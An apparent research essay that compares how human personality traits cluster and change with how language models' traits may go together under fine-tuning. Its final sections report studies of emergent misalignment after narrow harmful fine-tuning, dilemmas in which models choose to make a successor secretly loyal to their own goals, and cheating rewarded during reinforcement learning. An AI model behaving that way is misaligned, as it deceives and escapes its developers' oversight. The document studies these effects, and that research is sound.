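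Lasting traits also rule out full ergodicity. If everyone had the same long-run average honesty, psychologists would have no trait of honesty to study. Yet Speelman, Parker and colleagues, in *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, found that assuming ergodicity was the norm in a year of articles from three major journals. Fine-tuning breaks stationarity, because it is meant to change how a model typically behaves.

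### How big is the gap?

A failure of ergodicity matters little if correlations between people are similar to correlations within one person. Fisher's team compared the two in six existing datasets with dozens or hundreds of measurements per person. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with anxiety or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Another came from 535 Dutch volunteers who kept diaries. The team calculated within-person correlations from each person's reports over time. They calculated between-person correlations from one report per person, then repeated this with other reports.

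| Pair of measures | Across people | Within a person, on average | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .75 | .47 | .23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | .71 | .40 | .22 |
| Fear and avoidance | .46 | .23 | .23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.39 | −.35 | .22 |
| Good and bad mood (personality disorders) | .01 | .05 | .23 |
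| Good and bad mood (depression) | −.26 | −.33 | .28 |
| Good and bad mood (before mindfulness therapy) | −.50 | −.58 | .21 |
| Good and bad mood, low-energy feelings (Dutch diaries) | −.66 | −.46 | .21 |
| Good and bad mood, high-energy feelings (Dutch diaries) | −.43 | −.39 | .22 |

In five of the nine rows, the two correlations differ by .08 or less, and none of the averages changes sign the way the typists' correlation did. The biggest gaps are among symptoms of anxiety and depression. That sample included both patients and healthy people. The two groups probably differed on every symptom at once, which would raise the correlations across people.

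Individuals differ widely from these averages. Depressed mood and worry correlated at .89 in one person and at −.11 in another. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .07 across people. The actual standard deviation is .22, so most of this variation is probably real.

Fisher and colleagues put more emphasis on a different result, that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their groups were the same people measured on different occasions, so the group correlations were bound to be similar. For single measures such as depressed mood, they report that scores varied 4 to 13 times as much within individuals as within groups. But the group figures appear to be the variation in group averages. An average of 78 unrelated scores varies about one-ninth as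 much as a single score, so averaging alone can explain a ratio of that size.

### When group evidence is still useful

Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that researchers can often get from groups to individuals by allowing for whatever makes people differ. If we compare only professional typists with one another, the ones who happen to be going faster make more errors, just as each of them would by speeding up. This works when we know what to hold constant. For typing it is experience, but for honesty and kindness it might be upbringing, intelligence, the rater's general impression or something nobody has measured.

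Comparisons between people can also support a causal theory, though they can't settle it alone. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. They argue that most psychological theories predict patterns both between people and within each person, and that researchers should test a theory against both. For example, if cheating makes people callous, cheats should be more callous than other people, and someone who takes up cheating should become more callous. The dark-trait questionnaires mainly test the first prediction.

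How much the between-person and within-person structures differ seems to depend on the data and the method. *Differences in the Between‐Person and Within‐Person Structures of Affect* followed the moods of 101 young adults over 100 daily sessions and treats the difference as a matter of degree. *Are we on the same page?* analysed 12 datasets of momentary emotions and favours the view that the structures are different.

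### Looking for the Big Five in one person

The Big Five summarise how people differ from one another, but one person may not vary along the same dimensions from day to day. In *The Big Five as states* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1998), 22 students rated themselves on 30 items every day for 90 days. The researchers calculated how the items correlated over time for each student. When they averaged these correlations across students, the factors substantially matched the usual Big Five, but the match was worse for individual students.

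An average can be accurate and still describe almost nobody. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) give the example of a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox. The crowd's average guess was right, but only one person guessed the correct weight, 1,197 pounds, and individual guesses ranged from below 1,000 to above 1,400. But part of the mismatch in the students' diaries may be noise. With 90 days of data, the estimate of a correlation that is really zero will typically be off by about .11, and averaging over 22 students removes most of that error.

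Later diary studies have also had mixed results. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* (2022) found that five factors fitted the data well both between and within people, in samples totalling 1,041 people. Schock, Hausinger and Pletzer (2024), in *Downscaling with benefits*, analysed about 10,000 diary entries from 144 people and found that the within-person structure differed from one person to the next, although some narrower parts of personality had a similar structure between and within people. A model fitted to many people's daily variation can therefore describe the typical person well but be wrong about particular people.

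Even if the same five factors appear at both levels, the correlations between them can differ. Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian, in *It depends how you look at it*, sent 115 Australian managers five signals per working day for three weeks. At each signal the managers rated how tense, frustrated or sad they felt and how hard and systematically they were working. More neurotic managers were less conscientious, with a correlation of −.45 on an ordinary questionnaire and −.26 between their average ratings over the three weeks. But within individual managers, the average correlation was +.11. Managers worked slightly harder when they were more tense, perhaps because deadlines cause both. The effect was small and varied a good deal, but the correlation was not negative for 72% of the managers.

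This is a problem for the view that the general factor of personality is a mechanism inside each person, because such a mechanism should make people more diligent at the same moments it makes them calmer. It is less of a problem if the factor only describes how people differ. Little research seems to have looked for the factor in single individuals.

The result most relevant to vice comes from *Translating trait to state assessment*, which repeatedly measured two sides of narcissism in the same people: admiration (self-promotion) and rivalry (hostility to competitors). The two correlated at .49 across people but at −.05 within a person. People who promote themselves more than others do also tend to be more hostile to rivals, but they are no more hostile than usual while promoting themselves. Random error weakens within-person correlations, but probably not enough to explain a gap this wide.

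The same study also contains a pattern more like a general factor. At moments when people reported more admiration, they also reported being more outgoing, conscientious, emotionally stable and open, but not more agreeable. However, these are self-ratings, and a good mood could produce a halo effect across all of them.

### Which comparison fits a model?

Researchers who say that two traits "go together" in language models could be comparing any of four things, and each has a different human counterpart:

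- Separately built models, such as one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. These are most like different people, so between-person correlations are the natural comparison. A questionnaire study of 50 models is of this type.
- Personas within one model, such as the saboteur and the patient teacher that a single model can play. Between-person correlations are relevant here too, and so are people's beliefs about them, because the model learned these characters from writing about many different people.
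- Contexts for one persona, such as the Assistant answering a question about code and then one about a marriage. Diary studies and Mischel's if–then profiles are the closest human evidence.
- One model before and after training. The closest human evidence comes from therapy and other attempts to change one trait while tracking the rest.

Diary studies are only partly relevant to training because they measure passing states. A manager who works harder on tense days might work worse if he became permanently tense.

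As with typists, correlations across separately built models don't necessarily show how any one model changes with training. Newer models might be both more honest and more polite than older ones because their developers spent more on post-training. Training one of the newer models to be more polite could still make it less honest if it learned to flatter.

If the persona selection model is right, the objection from ergodicity is much weaker. On that theory, fine-tuning mostly changes which character the model plays, and the difference between two characters is like the difference between two people. Replacing a beginner typist with a professional brings more speed and fewer errors, while telling the beginner to hurry brings more speed and more errors. Between-person correlations predict the first result but not the second, so their value as a guide to fine-tuning depends on whether it is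 more like replacing a typist or hurrying one.

Researchers could test whether training selects a different character or puts pressure on the existing one by fine-tuning a model to be more diligent and then checking how anxious its answers are on unrelated subjects. Selecting a different character should make the model calmer, since conscientious people tend to be calm, while pressure on the existing character might make it slightly more tense. The test would work only if the model had learned both patterns from its training text, and the link between pressure and tension may be too weak to detect.

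Researchers studying models can also run experiments instead of inferring change from correlations. Ben-Shachar (2019), in *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects*, recommends controlled experiments to avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides who gets which treatment. In a human trial, random assignment reveals the effect on the average person, as Adolf and Fried note, but nobody can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. Betley's team could do nearly that by training one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code. Their result is direct evidence about how GPT-4o changes. Applying it to another company's model again depends on Molenaar's homogeneity condition, because the two models may respond differently to the same training.

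## When one trait is changed, do other traits follow?

The closest human counterpart to fine-tuning is a psychological intervention meant to change one trait. In studies of these interventions, the target trait usually changes somewhat and the other traits change little. However, most of these studies were too small to detect the spillover we would expect from the ordinary correlations between traits.

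Researchers usually report a change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Suppose a course makes people more diligent by d = .50, a good result, and diligence and calmness correlate at .20. If calmness changes in proportion to the correlation, it will rise by .50 × .20, or .10. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 64 for the change in diligence. A smaller trial that finds no change in calmness can rule out a strong link between the traits but could miss a weak one.

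### Therapy and distress

The largest body of evidence comes from psychotherapy. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) pooled 207 studies that tracked personality traits during treatment, and found marked changes (for example, d = .37) over an average of 24 weeks. Few therapists tried to change personality. They were mostly treating problems such as anxiety and depression, so neuroticism is the closest thing to a target trait. According to Brent Roberts, who led the review, neuroticism fell the most, and the other Big Five traits, except openness, changed by small but statistically significant amounts. Most of the change came in the first month.

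When other traits change along with neuroticism, it looks as if the change in neuroticism caused the rest, but a general fall in distress could produce the same pattern. Depressed people go out less and so score lower on extraversion. When the depression lifts, their scores return to normal, even if their underlying sociability never changed.

Roberts thinks this is only part of the explanation, because the changes lasted well over a year after therapy and also appeared in studies of people who were not in distress. A 2009 drug trial by Tang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those taking the antidepressant paroxetine reported nearly seven times as much change in neuroticism as those taking a placebo, and three and a half times as much in extraversion. Relief from depression cannot explain that difference. But the drug may act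 on both traits directly, so the trial doesn't show that becoming calmer makes people more sociable.

### Working on one trait at a time

In other studies, healthy people choose a trait they want to change. In *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018), 377 psychology students chose tasks from weekly lists for 15 weeks and regularly rated their own personalities. An extraversion task might be introducing yourself to someone new. Students who completed two such tasks a week became about 0.17 standard deviations more extraverted over the semester. Signing up for tasks without completing them did not help.

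Tasks designed for one trait generally did not predict growth in the others, except that agreeableness tasks predicted small gains in extraversion and conscientiousness. These gains were about as large as the gain in agreeableness itself, which was not statistically significant. Hudson and colleagues suggest that being warm to people requires some socialising, but they also warn that a few of their many comparisons could be false positives.

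This is good evidence that practising one trait does not transform the rest, but poor evidence against weak links, because at a correlation of .20 a gain of .17 in one trait would raise another by only about .03. The researchers did not decide who completed the tasks, and students who were already changing may have found them easier to complete. In two earlier randomised experiments (*Volitional personality trait change*, 2015), they assigned people to set weekly goals, but the goal-setting increased trait change in only one experiment.

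A larger trial used a smartphone app that coached people for three months. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, enrolled 1,523 adults, some of whom had to wait a month before starting. People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of d = .52, and their friends, relatives or partners reported an increase of .35. People who wanted less of a trait reported a decrease of .58, but their friends, relatives or partners reported a decrease of only .22, which was not significant.

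The changes were uneven even within a single trait. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, looked at the narrower parts of each trait in the 552 people who completed the second questionnaire:

| Goal | Part of the trait | Self-reported change after three months (d) |
|---|---|---|
| More extraversion | Sociability | .89 |
| | Energy | .20 (not significant) |
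| | Assertiveness | .12 (not significant) |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | .64 |
| | Organisation | .42 |
| | Responsibility | −.09 (not significant) |

Psychologists class sociability and assertiveness as parts of one trait, extraversion, because sociable people tend to be assertive. But people who became much more sociable did not report becoming much more assertive. They may have wanted only to be more sociable. Olaru and colleagues note that most people in the extraversion group were single men, who perhaps hoped to meet a partner. The people who chose to become more conscientious became more productive but not more responsible, and responsibility is the part of conscientiousness closest to a moral virtue.

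Observers' reports on the extraversion group differed from the participants' own. Observers reported a rise in assertiveness by the six-month follow-up but no significant change in sociability. Either the participants were wrong about how they had changed, or the observers, who had known them for years, were slow to notice.

The app trial produced some spillover. People felt more comfortable with themselves whichever trait they had chosen to change, probably because all the programmes included self-reflection exercises. This side effect of the coaching would have happened even if the traits were unrelated.

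Participants' expectations could also distort the results. They knew which trait they were supposed to be changing, so they may have exaggerated the change in it and not thought to report changes in others. Expectations could therefore hide spillover or create it. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) calls for future trials to compare interventions with other active programmes, and to collect behavioural measures and reports from acquaintances as well as self-reports.

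Recent work has not changed the overall picture. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, a small randomised trial from 2025, tested an app and coaching calls in people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults. Conscientiousness rose by d = .93, but the trial found no effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety. Given a negative correlation of .30 between conscientiousness and neuroticism, neuroticism should have fallen by about .28, but only 44 people completed the trial, so it could easily have missed a change of that size.

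### Practising kindness and the dark traits

The clearest report of spillover concerns the dark triad. Nathan Hudson gave 467 students tasks meant to change their Big Five traits and measured their narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy weekly for about four months. Neuroscience News' *A Surprising Way to Tamper Ugly Dark Triad Personality Traits* reports that only the agreeableness tasks reduced all three. One of these tasks was to give a charity money they would normally spend on themselves. The dark traits fell even in students who had said they wanted more of them, so these students were not simply reporting the change they hoped for.

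But agreeableness and the dark traits overlap in meaning. Someone who has spent four months practising kindness is less likely to agree with the Short Dark Triad's statement about quick and nasty payback, so that answer is partly a measure of kindness. According to Neuroscience News, the dark traits fell by more than the change in agreeableness could explain, which suggests that the overlap accounts for only part of the drop. The overlap could still explain the whole drop, though, because an agreeableness questionnaire may miss some of the kindness that the tasks taught. A better test would be whether the same students also cheated less when they thought nobody would know.

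### Exercising self-control

Research on self-control avoids this problem because the exercises and the tests have almost nothing in common. According to one popular theory, self-control resembles a muscle that tires with use but gets stronger with exercise. In a typical experiment, people spend two weeks brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand or avoiding slang. The researchers then give them an unrelated test, such as how long they can squeeze a handgrip.

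Malte Friese and colleagues pooled 33 such studies in 2017 and found an average improvement of .30 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. Small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates such averages. Corrections for that bias reduced the estimate to between .13 and .24. The improvements also tended to be larger when the comparison group had no task, and when supporters of the muscle theory helped run the study. Some spillover may be real, but it is small, and expectations could explain part of it. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the theory, that self-control tires with use. One correction for publication bias reduced that effect from .62 to about zero.

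### Therapy for violent men in Liberia

Most of these studies involved students and other volunteers with ordinary faults. A trial in Monrovia, Liberia, recruited 999 men involved in crime and violence, with an average age of 25. Some were former fighters, and many sold drugs or stole. A lottery assigned half of them to eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise different reactions. Local facilitators, most of them former fighters or criminals, taught the men to control their impulses, handle anger and think of themselves as ordinary members of society. A second lottery gave half of all the men $200.

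Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017), in *Reducing Crime and Violence*, found that the benefits of therapy alone faded within a year, while those of therapy followed by cash lasted. The cash raised the men's incomes for only a few months, but the researchers suspect that it gave them time to practise living differently.

Ten years later, the researchers found and interviewed 833 of the men. An overall index of antisocial behaviour was .25 standard deviations lower in men who had received therapy and cash than in those who had received neither. For therapy alone it was .20 lower, just short of statistical significance. The following figures from Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, break the result down, with thefts converted to standard deviations:

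| Outcome after ten years | Therapy alone | Therapy and cash |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts and robberies | −.20 | −.18 |
| Fights and disputes | −.14 | −.13 |
| Yelling, bullying, cheating and similar acts | −.06 | −.06 |
| Abuse of a partner | .03 | −.08 |
| Alcohol and drug use | −.06 | −.10 |
| Patience and planning ahead | .13 | .25 |
| Self-control | .18 | .12 |
| Law-abiding identity and values | −.04 | .10 |

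Thefts fell from 1.8 per man every two weeks to roughly 0.9. Abuse of partners, drug use and values hardly changed. The men seem to have become more patient and less inclined to steal, but not better people in every respect.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of .1 to .2, so partner abuse could have fallen as much as fighting did. The therapists also worked on several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial whether patience, for example, led to honesty.

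The men reported their own crimes, and those who had received therapy may have told the interviewers what they wanted to hear. Blattman and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the sessions emphasised law-abiding values and avoiding drugs, yet the men did not claim much improvement in either. At the one-year follow-up, Liberian researchers also spent several days getting to know 240 of the men. Their conclusions about stealing, gambling, marijuana use and homelessness matched the survey answers about 80% of the time.

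Almost all the benefit went to the quarter of men who had been most antisocial at the start. Their index fell by 0.91 with therapy alone and by 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other three quarters barely changed.

### Character education

Positive Action is one of the best-tested school programmes for teaching good character directly. It gives children short, frequent lessons on managing their feelings, treating others well, being honest and looking after their health. In a randomised trial of 20 schools in Hawaii, fifth-graders who had received the programme reported less than half as much violence and substance use as those who had not.

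But a large US government evaluation of seven character programmes, including Positive Action, found no overall improvement in children's behaviour. Even the good results from Hawaii are weak evidence about how traits are linked, because the lessons covered almost every virtue the researchers might have measured. To find out whether teaching honesty also makes children kinder, a school would have to teach honesty alone.

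### Does a good act excuse a bad one?

Some psychologists predict that encouraging one good act will make the next one less likely, an effect they call moral licensing. Someone who has just given to charity, for example, may feel that they have earned the right to be selfish. The opposite prediction, called consistency, is that people who have done one good thing come to see themselves as good and do more.

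Early evidence for licensing looked strong, but three attempts to replicate it, one of them with 940 people, found no licensing. In the original 2009 study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked students to write stories about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, and then invited them to donate to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, and the others gave $5.30.

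Meta-analytic estimates of moral licensing have also shrunk. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated an average effect of d = .31, and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two corrections. One reduced the effect to .18 and the other to −.05, which is practically zero.

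Moral licensing may depend on whether others are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 people. The effect was .65 when others could observe the participants and .13 when they could not. After the researchers corrected for publication bias, there was still moderate evidence for licensing under observation. If this is right, people are mostly relying on a good reputation to excuse bad behavior, rather than feeling privately entitled to it.

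The best-known evidence for consistency comes from a 1966 study in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier been asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. When the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, about 47% agreed to the large sign. An earlier request therefore made people more likely to agree even when it was on a different subject, though the effect was smaller than when the subject was the same.

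Later studies found much weaker effects. Meta-analyses in the 1980s put the average correlation between .1 and .2, without the corrections that Kuper and Bott later used. In 2019 Alexander Maki and colleagues examined whether one environmentally friendly act leads to others, and found that people's intentions improved slightly but their behaviour hardly changed.

A licensing effect of d = .31 is equivalent to a correlation of about .15, so the uncorrected estimates for licensing and consistency are roughly equal in size but opposite in direction. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists conditions that might determine which occurs. Recent good acts that required no sacrifice are supposed to encourage licensing, while acts that are long past or required sacrifice are supposed to encourage consistency. Thinking of a good act as a commitment instead of as progress towards a goal is also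 supposed to encourage consistency. Donnelly adds that the question is not well understood. Most of these experiments also measure only the next act or two, so even a reliable effect might be weak evidence of a lasting change of character.

### Changes after brain damage

Brain damage can change a person far more than any course of tasks. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, a respected accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from the underside of his frontal lobes. He then lost his savings in a venture that others had warned him against, could not hold a job and divorced twice. His intelligence remained well above average. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later found that he could still reason normally about moral dilemmas, so he still knew right from wrong, but that knowledge no longer guided how he lived.

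Such changes can be reversed. In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported on a schoolteacher who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong. Doctors found a tumour pressing on the same part of the brain, and his urges disappeared after they removed it. The urges returned when the tumour grew back, and stopped again after a second operation.

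Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, causes wider changes. In 2015, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,397 dementia patients. Of those with the form that mainly affects behaviour, 37% had committed a crime during their illness, compared with 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the acts were thefts, traffic offences, trespassing and unwanted sexual advances. Violence was less common, occurring in 6% of the first group and 2% of the Alzheimer's patients. In a smaller study by Mario Mendez and colleagues, patients who had behaved this way knew that their acts were wrong and said they felt remorse, but did not act on that remorse.

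These patients provide the strongest human evidence that many bad traits can appear together. They become impulsive, tactless and indifferent to other people's feelings, often within a few years. But not all the changes are moral ones. Patients also develop apathy, repetitive habits and a craving for sweet food, while their memory and sense of direction often remain good in the early stages. Few plan to hurt anyone. The disease spreads through neighbouring tissue, so these traits may change together because they depend on the same parts of the brain, rather than because one vice leads to another.

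## Why do human traits go together, and do the causes apply to language models?

In frontotemporal dementia, many faults appear together because one disease attacks neighbouring brain tissue. In healthy people, traits go together for several reasons. If the same causes applied to a language model, its traits should go together in much the same way.

### Shared genes

Geneticists have studied externalizing behaviour more than any other bundle of traits. This is psychologists' term for problems of poor restraint, such as drug use, heavy drinking and delinquency. In 2002 Robert Krueger and colleagues looked for the bundle's causes in 1,048 seventeen-year-old twins.

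Twin studies of this kind compare, for example, one twin's drinking with the other twin's stealing. Suppose these correlate at .30 in identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, and at .20 in fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Halving the shared genes lowers the correlation by .10, so genes contribute twice that, or .20, to the .30 correlation in identical twins, and a shared home contributes the other .10.

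Krueger's team estimated that genes explain 81% of the differences between people in the factor common to all these problems. *Examining associations between genetic and neural risk for externalizing behaviors* gives a range of 81 to 84% from twin research. But these figures are the heritability of what the problems share, which may not be much. If the factor correlates .60 with drinking and .60 with stealing, the two behaviours will correlate at only .36, and genes will account for .29 of the .36.

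In 2021 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues looked for the factor in DNA. They combined genetic studies of seven traits, covering about 1.5 million people of European ancestry, and found that a single genetic factor, associated with more than 500 places in the genome, fitted them all. *Genes regulating levels of ω‐3 long‐chain polyunsaturated fatty acids* lists the seven traits: ADHD, problem drinking, cannabis use, smoking, willingness to take risks, age at first sex and number of sexual partners. The list doesn't include lying, theft or cruelty. The genes seem to affect restraint and appetite for risk rather than malice. Repeat offenders also tend to have little restraint and a large appetite for risk.

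Claims that people inherit the general factor of personality are weaker. In 2008 Rushton and two colleagues estimated from twins' questionnaires that genes explain about half of the differences between people in this factor. But genes may also affect how flatteringly people describe themselves. If so, identical twins would give similarly flattering answers, and the factor would look heritable even if it consisted entirely of flattery. Ratings by other people could rule this out, but the general factor tends to shrink in studies that use several raters.

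Language models have no genes, but their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, resemble genes in that each can affect many behaviours. The behaviours a weight affects depend on training, so genetic links between human traits are no reason to expect the same traits to go together in models.

### Partners who match on different traits

Traits can look genetically linked even if they have no genes in common. Suppose kindness and honesty depend on separate genes, but kind people tend to marry honest people, a pattern geneticists call cross-trait assortative mating. Their children will inherit some of both, and after a few generations kind people will tend to be honest. According to *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, the link first appears between the genes a child gets from each parent. Over later generations,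 the reshuffling of DNA also brings the linked variants together on the same chromosome.

Partners match across different traits. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports a median correlation of .13 between a mental health condition in one partner and a different condition in the other, almost as high as the .14 for the same condition in both. In *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ*, which used data from 2,936 families, women's IQ correlated with their husbands' height at .18, and men's IQ with their wives' height at .11.

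Even weak matching between partners can build up a correlation between traits over generations. If two traits are entirely inherited and start out unrelated, their correlation in each new generation is the average of the correlation across partners (one partner's first trait with the other's second) and the correlation within each parent. If the correlation across partners is .13, the traits correlate at .065 in the children and about .10 in the grandchildren, and the correlation levels off at .13. Real traits are only partly inherited, so the effect on them is smaller.

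In 2022 Richard Border and colleagues compared many pairs of traits and found that correlations between partners' traits accounted for 74% of the variation in estimated genetic correlations. This doesn't prove that mating caused the genetic correlations, because traits with shared genes could also lead partners to match. But past matching leaves a trace in DNA. If people mated at random, the variants on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes would not predict those on the even-numbered ones, and Border's team found that for some traits they do. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* concludes that cross-trait mating, in which people with one trait tend to have children with people who have another, could by itself explain many of the reported genetic links between depression and other psychiatric disorders.

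When two traits go together only because people with one tend to have children with people who have the other, changing one trait does not change the other. If kindness and honesty were linked only in this way, a course that made someone kinder would not affect their honesty. Nothing inside a language model corresponds to this process.

### Childhood adversity and its consequences

A single bad experience can also affect several traits. *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* cites a meta-analysis in which genes explained 56% of the variation in antisocial personality and behaviour, and environmental influences, including trauma, explained the rest. In 2017 Karen Hughes and colleagues pooled 37 studies of childhood adversity, such as abuse or a parent's imprisonment. Adults who had experienced at least four kinds of adversity had more than seven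 times the odds of problem drug use compared with those who had experienced none, and the association with violence was similarly strong.

Those odds exaggerate the effect of adversity if violent parents also pass on genes for poor restraint. Adoption studies help separate the two influences because one couple supplies the genes and another provides the home. *Childhood Antisocial Behavior and Adolescent Alcohol Use Disorders* describes a study that traced a genetic pathway from antisocial personality and drug problems in biological parents to conduct disorder (persistent aggression and rule-breaking) in children they had given up for adoption. The children later developed drug problems and antisocial personalities too.

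When one behaviour problem follows another, the first may have caused the second, in what is called a developmental cascade. For example, a boy who hits his classmates may lose his friends, start spending time with older truants, and learn from them to drink and steal. But one inherited weakness could also cause both fighting at eight and drinking at sixteen. *Alcohol Use Disorder and Antisocial and Borderline Personality Disorders* favours shared causes for the link between personality disorders and alcohol problems. In one twin study it cites, the genetic influences on impulsivity, novelty-seeking and aggression accounted for 40% of the genetic variation in alcohol dependence.

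Training a language model also has stages, and an early habit can affect what the model learns later. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's better attempts at a task. If a model happens to cheat early on and is rewarded for it, it will cheat more often, so there will be more cheating to reward. This is a kind of cascade, but it doesn't involve parents, friends or a body under stress, so it may not link the same traits that a human childhood does.

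### Traits that strengthen each other

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that a general factor can appear without any common cause. In their mutualism model of intelligence, each ability grows towards its own limit, but growth in one ability also helps the others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. The abilities end up correlated even if their limits are unrelated. In 2012 Angélique Cramer and colleagues made a similar argument about personality. They suggested that people who like company go to more parties and become more at ease with strangers.

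A simplified version with two traits shows how little help is needed. Suppose a person's kindness settles at its own natural level plus a tenth of their honesty, and their honesty settles at its own level plus a tenth of their kindness. If the natural levels are unrelated and vary equally, kindness and honesty will correlate at

2 × .10/(1 + .10²) = .198,

slightly more than the average correlation among the Big Five in Schimmack's online sample (.17). But if a course raises someone's kindness by one point, their honesty will rise by only a tenth of a point. The correlation is twice as large as the spillover because it combines the effects in both directions. Under mutualism, then, a trial that found half the spillover implied by the correlation would be just what we should expect.

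Skills could reinforce each other in a similar way during a model's training. For example, learning to recognise when a user is upset might make a model both more tactful and better at giving advice. After training, an ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so it can't become kinder through months of kind acts, as a person might.

### Reputation

People treat someone differently once he has a bad reputation. In 2001 the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men with matched qualifications to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. One man in each pair claimed a criminal record. Employers called back 34% of the white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. Repeated rejection is one way a criminal record can lead to further crime, and it may also make a man think of himself as a criminal.

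This is the human cause with the closest counterpart in language models. What people write about AI systems becomes training text for later ones. If most of it describes AI as deceitful and hungry for power, a model that learns to play an AI assistant could pick up those traits from AI's reputation.

### Stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, such as news articles and science fiction passages. AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

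The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two options and told it that it was an AI assistant. In one, it had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents described situations similar to some of the dilemmas but not to others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training:

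| Pretraining text | Dilemmas similar to the documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect that extended to dilemmas they did not cover, while the bad stories had a small effect limited to the dilemmas they did cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories still chose the bad option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra bad stories now also did better than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of reputation would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

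The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. The experiment also shows that text can change how a model behaves, but not that text determines which traits go together. A more direct test would vary how traits are linked in the training text, for example by pretraining one model on stories in which untidy people lie and another on stories in which untidy people are honest. Researchers could then fine-tune both models to be untidy and measure their honesty.

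One negative result is more relevant to bundles. All four models became broadly misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, including the one trained on filtered text that contained little about AI but plenty about wicked people. Stories about wicked machines therefore do not seem necessary for emergent misalignment.

### Villains in the training text

Training on fiction strongly pushes a model to link one vice with another. A novelist who wants readers to distrust a character early on may make him rude to a waiter, and readers will then expect him to betray someone later. Real people are rude to waiters for many reasons, but a model has to learn this convention to predict novels well.

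In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the bad character in four models whose weights are public. They identified patterns of internal activity that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened, including patterns for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they artificially strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

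This is good evidence that the character comes partly from stories, but a relevant subject is not enough to bring it out. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the training replies, or phrasing typical of text written by models, also plays an important part. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Models had seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for reply length. Some apparent changes of character may therefore be changes of style.

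### Is a general change easier to learn?

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn either "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about medicine, and otherwise carry on as before". Both rules fit the training examples, but the general one is shorter, and training might favour it for that reason alone.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* shows how small the general change can be. Fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights independently, but the researchers produced broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which adds a single pattern of changes to a table of weights. They also produced it in a model with only half a billion weights. Neither result shows that a narrow change would have been harder to learn.

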